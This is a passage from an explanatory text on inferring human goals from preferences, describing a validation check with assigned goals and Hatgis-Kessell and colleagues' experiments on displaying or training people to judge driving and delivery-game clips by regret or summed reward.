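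The last check is to give people known goals, record what they do or say, and see whether the learner recovers those goals. It is the only one of the five that tests the inferred goal directly. The comparison should include the decisions an assistant would make with the inferred reward, preferably in a changed environment, because numerically similar reward functions can lead to different behaviour. This check is limited because people may pursue an assigned goal differently from their own. Someone who earns points for reaching a vegetarian café isn't tempted by the doughnut shop on the way, so a likelihood that ignores temptation could easily pass. A person's biases may also differ from one task to another.

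### Training people to fit the model

A designer who finds a mismatch would normally change the likelihood, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing how people express their preferences. Besides the rewording and training described earlier, they tested showing participants either the summed reward or the regret of each clip. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but their choices moved significantly towards the displayed quantity (p < 0.01, with about 40 people in each group), and the reward functions inferred from those choices led to near-optimal driving more often.

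This shows that people's judgements are easy to influence, but a designer can't use the method in practice because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the learner is trying to infer. Training people to judge clips by a particular quantity doesn't have this problem. When the researchers trained people to judge by regret, the learner inferred better reward functions from their choices. But a more accurate likelihood doesn't always improve the inferred goal. When they trained people to judge by summed reward, the choices fitted the assumed model better, but the inferred reward functions were worse than without training. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of summed reward, since many reward functions can explain the same comparisons.

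The reverse happened when people trained in regret moved to a new game. The training didn't carry over, possibly because it had tired them, yet the learner still inferred better reward functions from their choices. The researchers also tried changing the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" in a version of the delivery game with tunnels that led to random places. They wanted people to consider how much each clip improved the van's prospects, but the only significant shift was towards regret. Each group had ten people, so both findings need repeating.

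Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend these methods to change how people report their preferences, not what they want. In their games, the two are easy to distinguish because the researchers assigned the value of every outcome. When people have no settled view on a question, training them to answer in a certain way may partly determine the preference that the learner infers.
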